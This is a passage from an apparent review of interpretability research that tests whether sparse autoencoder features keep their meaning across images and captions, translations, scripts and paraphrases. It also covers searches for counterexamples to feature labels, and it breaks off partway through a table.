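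A score near 0.5 does not show that a feature has passed the test, because the score does not measure selectivity. A feature that fired on dogs in photographs and on tax law in captions could score 0.5.

Some features that responded to only one modality did not seem to encode modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction as a classifier and tested how well it separated images from text. Many directions did little better than guessing, which suggests that they encode something both modalities share. They attribute this mismatch to how an SAE selects features. For each input, the SAE computes a score for every feature, keeps only the highest scores and sets the rest to zero.

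Suppose an SAE keeps the 20 highest-scoring features for each input and sets the rest to zero. On a photograph of a surfboard, the surfboard feature scores 0.30 and ranks 15th, so it is kept. On the caption it scores 0.28, but many other features also score high on captions, so it ranks 24th and is set to zero. A researcher who looks only at the activations will record no response to the caption, although the two scores were almost the same.

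The team also looked for pairs of image and text features that work together. Their bridge score multiplies how often the two features are both active on matching inputs by the similarity of their directions. The strongest links were often between groups of features. For example, one image feature for surfboards was connected to several text features for different descriptions of surfing. It would be wrong to expect such a concept to have just one image feature and one exactly matching text feature.

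### Two directions for one concept

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the model itself contributes to the split. They write the embedding of an image as $\mathbf{x}$ and that of its caption as $\mathbf{y}$, and assume that

$$\mathbf{x} = \Phi\mathbf{z} = \sum_i z_i\,\boldsymbol{\phi}_i, \qquad \mathbf{y} = \Psi\mathbf{z} = \sum_i z_i\,\boldsymbol{\psi}_i.$$

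The number $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, and it is the same in the image and the caption. The vectors $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$ and $\boldsymbol{\psi}_i$ are the directions the model uses for the concept in images and in text. Lee's team tried to measure whether these directions are equal, as earlier methods had assumed.

They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings, and used the features' directions as estimates of $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$ and $\boldsymbol{\psi}_j$. To find features for the same concept, they calculated the coactivation correlation, which is the correlation between an image feature's activation and a text feature's activation across matching images and captions. They then measured the cosine distance between the two features' directions (one minus the cosine of the angle between them), which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular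 ones.

An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, and the distance between their directions was 0.42. For two features that responded to police officers, the distance was 0.50. In all four models tested, more strongly correlated pairs tended to have more similar directions, but even pairs with a correlation above 0.8 did not cluster near a distance of zero.

A distance of 0.42 means a cosine of 0.58 and an angle of about 55 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the baseball directions are far from unrelated. But the difference is large enough to matter for an SAE. Let $\rho$ be the cosine. If the SAE uses a single feature for baseball in both modalities, its best choice is the direction halfway between the two. The length of each original direction along this halfway line is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$,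 so the share of the squared length that the SAE fails to reconstruct is

$$1 - \frac{1+\rho}{2} = \frac{1-\rho}{2} = \frac{1-0.58}{2} = 0.21.$$

Using two features, one for each direction, removes this error. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not using the same feature in both modalities, so an SAE with enough features will learn two. Lee and colleagues prove this for concepts so rare that an input seldom contains more than one. Their result holds for any difference in direction, however small, so a split into two features shows that the directions differ but not that they are far apart.

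If the SAE has fewer features than there are directions, it has to merge some, and it tends to merge those that are close together, whether or not they belong to the same concept. A smaller SAE may therefore have more features that respond to both images and text without matching concepts more accurately.

Two problems call for caution about the measured distances. The model assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strength, but a caption such as "a boy at bat" leaves out the grass, the fence and the crowd. More seriously, SAE directions are estimates, and the study has no control showing how much two estimates differ within a single modality.

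Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same embeddings from the SigLIP2 model, with different random starting points, and matched each feature with its closest counterpart in another SAE. The average similarity was only 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 over the 512 most active ones. Estimation error alone would therefore give a distance of around 0.08 for frequent features, much less than 0.42, but it could fully explain a distance of 0.42 for rare ones. This comparison is approximate because the two teams used different SAEs, but it suggests that the difference in direction is real for common concepts and uncertain for rare ones.

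Lee's team suggests that the difference arises because CLIP's training aligns frequent concepts more closely, as they contribute more to the similarity between images and captions. Rare concepts should then have larger distances. But SAEs also estimate the directions of rare concepts less reliably, which would produce the same pattern.

### Attempts to find or train shared features

Several teams tried to overcome the split by changing how the SAE learns. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, added a penalty on the activations $z_i$ for an image and $w_i$ for its caption:

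$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

If both inputs activate the same feature with a strength of 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If they activate two different features at that strength, it is 2, so the penalty encourages the SAE to use shared features. The team also switched off the same random set of features for an image and its caption during training, so that the same features were available to both.

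They measured success partly through zero-shot classification, comparing the SAE activations of images and category names instead of their original embeddings. This classification fails if no feature responds to both modalities, because an image and the name of its category then share no active features. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy rose from 66% with a standard SAE to 84% with the new one. The original CLIP embeddings reached 92%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, accuracy rose only from 30% to 37%, compared with 69% for the embeddings.

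Kaushik and colleagues also introduced a score for single features:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, $b_j$ is its activation on text $j$, and $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of that image and text according to a different model. A feature that never responds to one of the modalities scores zero. This improves on the modality score because the imaginary feature for dogs and tax law would also score badly. Many more features scored highly with the new training than with the standard SAE. However, the score includes only inputs that activate the feature, so a feature that fired on most photographs of dogs but only one in a hundred captions about dogs could still score highly.

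The team also proved that a fully split set of features can always be replaced by one in which every image shares a feature with its caption. The proof allows one extra feature for each pair of image and caption, or millions for a typical training set. It shows that the embeddings do not require a complete split, but not that each concept can have its own shared feature.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, assumed that a shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and in text. In practice, they rewarded the SAE for giving similar activations to an image and its caption. Across six models, this reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly. One of their measures is the ratio of image-caption similarity that comes from shared features to similarity that comes from single-modality features. This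 ratio rose in every model, by a factor of between 1.6 and 13. They describe the rise as more than tenfold, but that is true of only one of the six models.

The team then removed all the features that responded to only one modality. This almost closed the modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions. In five of the six models, the removal changed scores for matching images with captions by about 0.02 or less. In the sixth, the base version of CLIP, the change was 0.125. Many of the removed features seem to have represented things that exist in only one modality, such as badly cropped images or patterns typical of written names. A feature for bad cropping should not respond to captions, so its lack of response to text is not a failure to detect the concept.

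Lee's team compared both methods with a simpler one that keeps the two separate SAEs and, after training, matches each image feature with one text feature to maximize total correlation. The table shows their results for CLIP. The retrieval columns give the share of cases in which the correct caption or image ranked first.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Image to caption | Caption to image | ImageNet accuracy |
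|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| With the penalty from Dhimoïla and colleagues | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| With the penalty from Kaushik and colleagues | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two SAEs, matched after training | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching features after training gave the best retrieval without increasing the reconstruction error. But it only gives two features the same number, rather than producing a single unit that responds to both images and text. The label "baseball" then applies to the pair, and neither feature would pass an image-text test by itself. Requiring exactly one partner for each feature also conflicts with the groups of related features that Papadimitriou's team found.

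The penalty from Dhimoïla and colleagues did not help here, although it had improved every model in their own study. Their SAE selects features one at a time, while Lee's selects them all at once, and the two studies also measured success differently. Whether a concept gets a shared feature therefore seems to depend on details of the SAE as well as on the model.

In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) examined 5,000 SAE features of LLaVA-NeXT, a model that processes images and text in the same layers and then writes an answer. A second model wrote one label from the images that activated a feature most and another from the text. The team classified 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal.

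A feature counted as multimodal if its image and text labels had a similarity of at least 0.8. Only 249 features had both labels. Of these, 223 would have qualified at a threshold of 0.7 and 23 at 0.9, so the count depends heavily on an arbitrary threshold. The labels were also not independent, because the labelling model saw the accompanying question and answer when it described the images, and the accompanying image when it described the text. Above all, similar labels show only that the images and the texts that activate a feature most strongly have a similar subject. Lanza and colleagues did not measure how often the features respond to new images and texts about that subject.

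In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained an SAE on Qwen2.5-VL, another model of this type, to use the same features throughout a connected region of an image, such as all the patches that show a bench. A language model judged whether the image and text descriptions of each feature agreed, and agreement improved by about 3% on average. The gain is small and again concerns descriptions rather than the features' responses to new inputs.

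### Whether the model or the SAE divides the concept

As with the "math" feature that did not fire on algebra, a failed image-text test may be due to the SAE rather than the model. If a baseball feature responds to photographs but not to captions, the model may represent baseball separately in images and text, or the SAE may have split a single representation into separate features.

There is clear evidence that SAEs cause part of the split. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Kaushik and colleagues changed only the SAE and recovered about 70% of the accuracy that the standard SAE had lost. CLIP stayed the same, so it cannot have caused that part of the loss. On ImageNet, the same change recovered only about 18%. The remaining loss may come from real differences between the modalities, or from the information that any SAE discards when it keeps only 32 features per input.

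Artificial data can help, because researchers know in advance whether a concept has one direction or two. Dhimoïla and colleagues created embeddings in which each shared concept had the same direction in both modalities. Even with no difference in direction, a standard SAE recovered the pattern of feature use with only 29% accuracy, compared with 52% for their version. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with a different kind of SAE. A single SAE did well when the directions were identical, but made more errors when they were close but different. A failed image-text test may therefore mean different things for different SAEs.

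Both explanations can be true of the same concept, because the SAE can exaggerate a real difference in the model. The baseball directions, for example, have a cosine of 0.58, so a caption about baseball produces 58% as much activity along the image direction as an equally strong image of baseball does. But if the SAE has a separate text feature for baseball, that feature matches the caption better, and the image feature may not be among the few that the SAE keeps, in which case it doesn't respond to the caption at all.

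For this reason, researchers should examine the model's embeddings before concluding that it separates a concept by modality. They can measure how far each caption's embedding extends along the direction of the image feature, without the step that sets low scores to zero. If captions about baseball consistently rank above other captions, the model has a shared direction that does not show up in the SAE's activations. The area under the ROC curve, which Quian Quiroga and colleagues used for the Jennifer Aniston neuron, would measure how well these scores separate baseball from other subjects, with one value for images and another for text.

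If the captions do not rank higher, the SAE may have estimated the image feature's direction poorly. Training two SAEs on separate halves of the images would show how much the direction of a baseball feature varies within one modality. The difference between the image and text directions would have to be clearly larger than that variation to be evidence that the model itself represents baseball differently in the two.

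## Translation and rewording tests on language models

A good translation keeps the content of a sentence almost unchanged, so a missed response is easier to interpret than in a test that uses photographs and captions. A photograph and its caption seldom have exactly the same content, and a feature that responds to only one of them may be detecting a concept that the other lacks. But a Russian version of an English sentence still differs in words, grammar and alphabet, and any of these could be the reason a feature stops firing.

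### One language in two alphabets

Serbian lets researchers change only the alphabet of a text. Its speakers write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts Cyrillic text into Latin without losing information. The word for water, for example, is "вода" in Cyrillic and "voda" in Latin. The two versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order.

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated news, travel and educational texts. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. Each of these four variants has three texts: the original sentence, a paraphrase, and a "random partner", an unrelated sentence of nearly the same length in the same language and script. This makes 3,600 texts in total. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers accepted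 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian without changes, and corrected the rest.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. Karne recorded which SAE features were active on the final token of each text, at every layer of Gemma-3-27B. By that point the model has processed the whole sentence. However, this method counts a feature as inactive if it fires on a politician's name but not on the final token.

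### Overlap between sets of active features

To compare two texts, Karne used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features active on both texts by the number active on at least one. If $F(s)$ is the set of features active on text $s$, then

$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}.$$

Suppose an English sentence and its Russian translation each activate 20 features and have 11 in common. Together they activate 20 + 20 − 11 = 29 different features, so the overlap is 11/29, or 0.38. Even with an overlap of 0.38, more than half of the features active on one text are also active on the other.

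The table gives the average overlap across all layers.

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

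An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, but their feature overlap is 0.39, three times the baseline of 0.13. For sets of 20 features, that is about 11 shared features instead of four or five. Some of the shared features evidently fire whatever the sentence is about, but six or seven depend on its content. The overlap was highest, at 0.57, in the lower-middle layers.

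Even changing only the script replaces about three in 20 features. Some of the replaced features may represent the script, in which case they should change.

Absolute Jaccard values depend on the model and the SAE. When Karne repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and a different kind of SAE, the overlap between the two Serbian scripts fell from 0.73 to 0.48, although the comparisons still ranked in the same order. A Jaccard value is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same SAE.

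### Misses by single features

For each sentence, Karne selected the features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, because such features probably respond to content. Karne then looked up their labels on Neuronpedia, which has labels for four layers, and discarded the one-third that did not simply describe content. Many of the discarded labels described punctuation, formatting or particular words.

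The remaining features should also fire on the other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they did not.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts was 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. The features missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). At layer 16, the miss rates for the two scripts did not differ detectably. However, a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" fired on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about infectious diseases but not on the Latin one.

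The fourfold gap is probably too large, because Karne selected features that had already fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, which favors those languages over Serbian. Neither Serbian script had that advantage, so the comparison between scripts is less biased.

The increase with depth should also be interpreted cautiously, because the features at layer 16 were less selective. They fired on about 22% of the unrelated random partners, compared with 4–6% at layer 53, so some of the hits at layer 16 may have nothing to do with the sentence's meaning. The more selective features at layer 53 depended more on the language and script.

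The high miss rates are consistent with the overlap between sets. If two texts share 11 of 20 active features, the other nine features active on the first text are inactive on the second. An overlap of 0.39 is high compared with unrelated sentences, but far below what perfectly invariant features would produce. It shows that the SAE has features that respond to content across languages, but not that any particular feature does so reliably. The miss rates were also measured on features that had already passed one translation test, so a feature chosen only because it fires on English text would probably miss Serbian more often.

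### What causes the misses

Miss rates are higher for forms of text that are rarer on the web. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. By one estimate, about 70% of online Serbian is in Latin letters. Karne suggests that features respond most reliably to the forms most common in a model's training data, but did not test this directly.

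The models also split the two scripts into tokens differently. Gemma uses about 2.3 tokens per word for Serbian in Cyrillic and 2.0 for the same text in Latin letters. Karne checked whether this explains why the sets of active features differ and found that it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. Karne did not check whether it explains the misses of single features.

Larger models seem to have fewer misses. With labels from Gemini in each case, the average miss rate for Serbian at the deepest layer tested was 54% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3, 33% in the 12-billion version and 26% in the 27-billion version. Three models from one family are not enough to predict the rate in the largest current models.

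When a feature stops firing after a text is translated or reworded, it is unclear how often this means that the model has lost the concept. Karne points out that a more general feature may fire instead.

The misses also do not always involve the labelled concept, as Karne's manual check showed. A feature labelled "emergency preparedness", for instance, fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The miss rates therefore measure how consistently a feature responds to one sentence in different forms. The rate at which it misses its labelled concept may be higher or lower.

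The results also don't give a miss rate for any single feature. The test at layer 53 covered 1,392 feature-sentence pairs across 555 features, or about two and a half sentences per feature. A pooled miss rate of 35% could mean that every feature misses about a third of Cyrillic sentences, or that about a third of the features miss all of them. Anyone who wants to rely on one feature would have to test it on many more sentences.

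Karne also notes that the study covers only three languages, two of which are closely related, and that the single-feature test used only Gemma models and Neuronpedia's labels. Miss rates could be quite different for a language such as Thai or Swahili.

### Features that belong to one script or language

According to Karne's summary, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of script. Text converted from other alphabets into Latin letters activated largely different features. Two differences may explain the contrast with the overlap of 0.73 between the Serbian scripts. Models rarely encounter most languages outside their usual alphabet, so the conversion makes the text unfamiliar as well as changing its letters. Verma's team also examined features associated with particular languages, whereas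 Karne compared all the features active on a sentence.

Such features exist, and they should not pass a translation test. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for them in Llama 3.2 1B using texts in 15 languages. For each feature they measured the share $p_k$ of tokens in language $k$ that activate it. They divided these shares by their sum to get $p'_k$ and calculated the entropy

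$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p'_k \ln p'_k.$$

The entropy is 0 if a feature fires in only one language, and ln 15, or about 2.7, if it fires equally often in all 15. To count as specific to a language, a feature also had to fire on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its texts, and to fire less than half as often in any other language.

Out of about two million features, 540 met these conditions, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features that responded to nine or more languages were more common in the early and middle layers. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features for one language, the model became worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on others. Activating them could make the model write in that language.

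This affects how to interpret an overlap below 1. A feature for French text should be inactive on Russian text, which lowers the overlap even if every content feature stays active. The effect is probably small for the features that Andrylie's team found, because they average about 36 per language, or two per layer, while the SAE keeps 32 features active on each token. But the team looked only for features that fire very often, so it would have missed rarer ones, such as a feature for a single French idiom.

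The labels of these features can also be misleading. For two features specific to English, a language model wrote long descriptions of conversation fragments and the structural elements of formal writing, without mentioning English. Presumably the examples were all in English, so nothing in them marked the language as distinctive. A user of these labels would expect the features to fire on a French conversation or a formal German report.

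### Sharing that depends on the answer format

A feature that fires in several languages could still be irrelevant to what the model does in them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the chains of features that lead from a prompt to an answer. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features replace the model's neurons in an approximate copy of the model. In a summary of the research, Anthropic asks whether a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" run side by side or share a common core. The evidence favours at least some sharing. Willison (2025) reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits.

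The circuits are hypotheses, because the copy does not match the model exactly. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested them by changing features in the original model. In one English example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The team suppressed a group of features for Texas and activated a group for California, found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A similar swap between languages would show whether the model can use features from one language in another. The team says its method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published examples are successes, so they do not show how common shared circuits are.

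*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that representations of different languages converge in the middle layers even when English does not dominate the training data. It attributes models' weaker performance in other languages partly to weak activation of features in the late layers. These findings match Karne's results, where overlap peaked in the lower-middle layers and Serbian misses became more common in later layers.

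Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, swapped features between languages. They had five small models solve school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six. For each pair of languages, they found the features active in both solutions to a problem and replaced those features' values in one solution with their values from the other. They then measured how much the model's prediction of the next token changed, using the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

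In Gemma-3-4B, two languages shared 87–96% of the active features, compared with 4–6% in Llama-3.2-3B. The low figure may partly reflect differences between the texts, because the models wrote a separate solution in each language rather than translating one.

The high figure for Gemma is weaker evidence than it looks, because its solutions also shared about 90% of their features when the problems were different. In a control experiment at one layer, values from a different problem disturbed the prediction no more (0.0081 per feature) than values from the same problem in another language (0.0088). At a layer of Qwen3-4B, where fewer features were shared, values from a different problem were more disruptive (0.0114) than values from the same problem in another language (0.0088). Gemma's shared features therefore resemble the invented unit B, which fires on almost everything.

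Bogdanov and Huang also examined what the most consistently shared features respond to, looking at nine that were active just before the answer in at least four languages. Six fired on punctuation where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. One of these, in Gemma, did so in all six languages, for example on the full stop after "final answer is 30". The researchers attribute this to the final answers always being numbers. A digit followed by a full stop looks much the same in German as in English, so a feature could fire in all six languages without responding to any of the mathematics.

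Karne's study controls for this problem with its random partners. Unrelated sentences also tend to end in a full stop, so a feature that responded only to the end of a sentence would fire on them too. The features at layer 53 rarely fired on them. To check the feature in Gemma, researchers could test it on solutions whose answers are written as words, and on texts in which a number and a full stop appear in the middle of the reasoning.

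More sharing between languages in an SAE also does not necessarily make that sharing more useful. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of SAEs to produce similar activations for the same problem in every language. By one measure, similarity between languages increased at nearly every layer, but the swaps became less disruptive per shared feature at only 39 of the 78 layers tested.

### Rewording within one language

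A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the language and script, so it should be the easiest of these tests to pass. Karne's features missed 7–15% of English paraphrases. But these features had already fired in two languages, and other features can do much worse.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features that represent psychology's "Big Five" personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For each trait, they had a language model write 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, but one gives the reaction of someone who scores high on the trait and the other gives the reaction of someone who scores low. For example, after a friend's break-up, an agreeable person offers warm support, while a less agreeable person focuses on practical matters.

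Zhang and colleagues checked whether the features depended on particular words by having a model paraphrase all the pairs and then applying their selection criteria again. A feature had to fire on at least 20% of either the high-scoring or the low-scoring sentences, and the number of sentences that activated it had to differ by at least 80 between the two groups. All five chosen features passed. The table gives the counts for the paraphrased sentences and the rates they imply if each count is out of 500.

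| Trait | Fires on high-scoring reactions | Fires on low-scoring reactions | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 224 | 64 | 55% | 13% |
| Conscientiousness | 349 | 20 | 30% | 4% |
| Extraversion | 446 | 148 | 11% | 30% |
| Neuroticism | 252 | 101 | 50% | 20% |
| Openness | 208 | 113 | 58% | 23% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features have "semantic depth". In their counts, each feature still responds more to one end of its trait than to the other, so its selectivity is preserved. But the features for agreeableness and openness miss more than half of the sentences they should respond to, even under a generous counting rule that requires a feature to fire on only one token in the sentence.

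The paraphrases may also have been too similar to the originals. In the published example, "warm, empathetic support" becomes "gentle, understanding encouragement", and a feature that responds to kind-sounding adjectives would fire on both. The paraphrasing model was told to preserve the meaning, but it wasn't told to avoid the words a feature might depend on. A harder test would use paraphrases written specifically to defeat a feature.

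### Comparing changes of wording with changes of meaning

A paraphrase test also needs sentences with different meanings, because a unit that never changes would pass a test on paraphrases alone. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) call a representation invariant if it stays nearly the same across paraphrases and differs between sentences with different meanings. Their data set has 1,400 groups of sentences, each with one starting sentence, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. Half of the sentences with a different meaning change only a detail, and the other half change the subject entirely. For the starting question "What is the official language of France?", a sentence of the first kind asks about the national currency of France, and one of the second kind asks about the longest river in South America.

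For any direction in the model's activity space, the team calculates the ratio

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{mean squared change when the meaning changes}}{\text{mean squared change when only the wording changes}}.$$

This calculation has been used to find groups of directions in whole layers, but it also works for a single unit. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on the starting sentence, 9, 11 and 8 on three paraphrases, and 0, 1 and 4 on three sentences with other meanings. The mean squared change is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 for the paraphrases and (100 + 81 + 36)/3, or about 72, for the other sentences. Dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of about 36. A unit whose activation changes as much with wording as with meaning has a ratio near 1.

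In nine language models, Dasgupta and colleagues swapped the part of the activity along the directions with the highest ratios between sentences. Swaps between paraphrases barely changed the next-token predictions (KL divergence of 0.03–0.05). Swaps between sentences from the same group with different meanings gave 0.34–0.43, and swaps between unrelated sentences gave about 0.98. The team had chosen the directions using other sentences from the same groups, which makes the result more convincing. However, swapping the rest of the activity also affected the predictions, even between paraphrases, so the chosen directions probably do not contain all of the meaning.

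The directions also differ between groups of sentences, so the study did not find one direction that represents a concept wherever it occurs. Its criterion is based on the meaning of the whole sentence. A feature for France should respond equally to questions about the country's language and its currency, but it would score low on this criterion because the questions have different meanings. To test a feature for one concept, researchers have to remove that concept from the sentence and leave the rest unchanged.

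### When a small change of meaning changes many features

The comparison between wording and meaning would be simpler if the set of active features changed in proportion to the meaning. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with sentences such as "This is a shovel." They added up to five adjectives before the noun, as in "This is a yellow shovel", and measured which features remained active on the noun. If $F_0$ is the set of features active on the noun alone and $F_k$ the set after adding $k$ adjectives, the share of lost features is

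$$R_k = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}.$$

When adjectives were added to a noun, 20–60% of the original features typically stopped activating, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share rose with each adjective. The main results come from a very small version of Gemma 3, but Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar trends in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

By comparison, an overlap of 0.39 means that roughly 44% of the features active on an English sentence are inactive on its Russian paraphrase. The two studies measured features at different positions and mostly in different models, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, adding an adjective can apparently replace as many features as changing the language, script and wording together. An overlap of 0.39 therefore cannot mean that the model preserves 39% of the meaning.

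Bolik's team also compared the features with people's ratings of how typical things are of their category. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so if active features followed human concepts closely, "robin" should share more of them with "bird" than "penguin" does. In most categories, the overlap in active features had essentially no correlation with the human ratings, although it did partly recover which things belong to the same category. For the adjectives, the team had no human ratings and relied on the reasonable assumption that they leave the noun's concept in place. The team cautions that the results may not carry over to paraphrases.

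In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. Of these, about 80% had a score near zero on the noun, and few had a strongly negative score. A feature can therefore stop firing without strong evidence in the sentence against its concept. As with captions in vision-language models, researchers can learn more from a feature's score before the threshold is applied than from whether it fired. If a feature does not fire on a Serbian sentence, the score would show whether it came close to firing or did not respond to the content at all.

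## Searches for counterexamples to a feature's label

Translations and paraphrases test every feature in the same way. A researcher can also test a particular label by looking for texts that would prove it wrong. For a feature labelled "reasoning", these would be texts that activate the feature but contain no reasoning, and texts that contain reasoning but don't activate it.

### What the strongest examples leave out

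Researchers usually support a label with a list of the texts that activate the feature most. This list cannot include misses (texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature), and it can include false positives (texts that activate the feature but don't fit the label) only if the researcher's collection contains them. Suppose a feature fires on the words "First, I need to". In a collection of worked mathematics problems, its top texts will all be solution steps, so the label "reasoning step" will fit them all. The feature would also fire on a recipe containing those words, but the researcher would have to test recipes to discover this.

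In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration that one dataset can provide good evidence for a neuron's label that other datasets contradict. They ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, using Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia set, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, the top sentences described a character taking out an object, such as a document from a briefcase.

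Like neuron 221, other neurons had different patterns in different collections, and the average neuron had 2.5 across the four. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of neurons' top sentences, but in only 14% of the random sets. Top sentences for random directions in BERT's activity space had patterns about as often (82%), so a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron has a special role.

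Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. The four collections occupy different regions, so each has different sentences at its edge. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that were not there.

Part of the effect may come from comparing strong responses with weak ones. The activations of the top ten sentences overlapped in only 38% of the comparisons between two collections. In the rest, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so ranking both collections together would have produced a single pattern. Some directions were also consistently related to particular words. In 1.9% of pairings between a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as activation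 increased in all four collections, far more than chance would produce.

### Inserting a few words into unrelated text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether SAE features can be as misleading as BERT's neurons. Earlier studies had found "reasoning features" by comparing a model's activity on step-by-step solutions and on other text. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that responds to those words would show the same difference.

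Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- It does not fire on other text that merely contains phrases associated with reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It remains stable when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different vocabulary, tone or style without changing its logic.

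The first two conditions limit false positives, while the first and third limit misses.

To find candidates, the team used two collections of reasoning, one of difficult mathematics problems with detailed solutions and one of questions on many subjects. They compared each collection with general web text, in samples of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in every sample. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

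$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation on reasoning} - \text{mean activation on other text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

The main experiments covered seven layers in three models. For each layer and each collection, the team kept the 100 features with the highest $d$, which gave 14 lists. In the Gemma 3 models, the two lists for the same layer shared only 11 to 32 features. This small overlap is a reason for doubt, because features that represented reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

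The team then tested each candidate feature with token injection. They found the words and short phrases that activated the feature most in the reasoning texts, then inserted a few of these into 500 samples of web text. For example, they put three tokens (about 5% of a sample) at the start or scattered them through the sample. They tried eight ways of inserting words and classified each feature by whichever had the largest effect, again measured with Cohen's $d$.

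The table combines all 14 lists. Its last column gives the probability that a random sample with inserted words activates the feature more than a random unaltered sample does, assuming activations follow bell curves with equal spread.

| Class | Cohen's $d$ | Share of the 1,400 candidates | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% | 71% or more |
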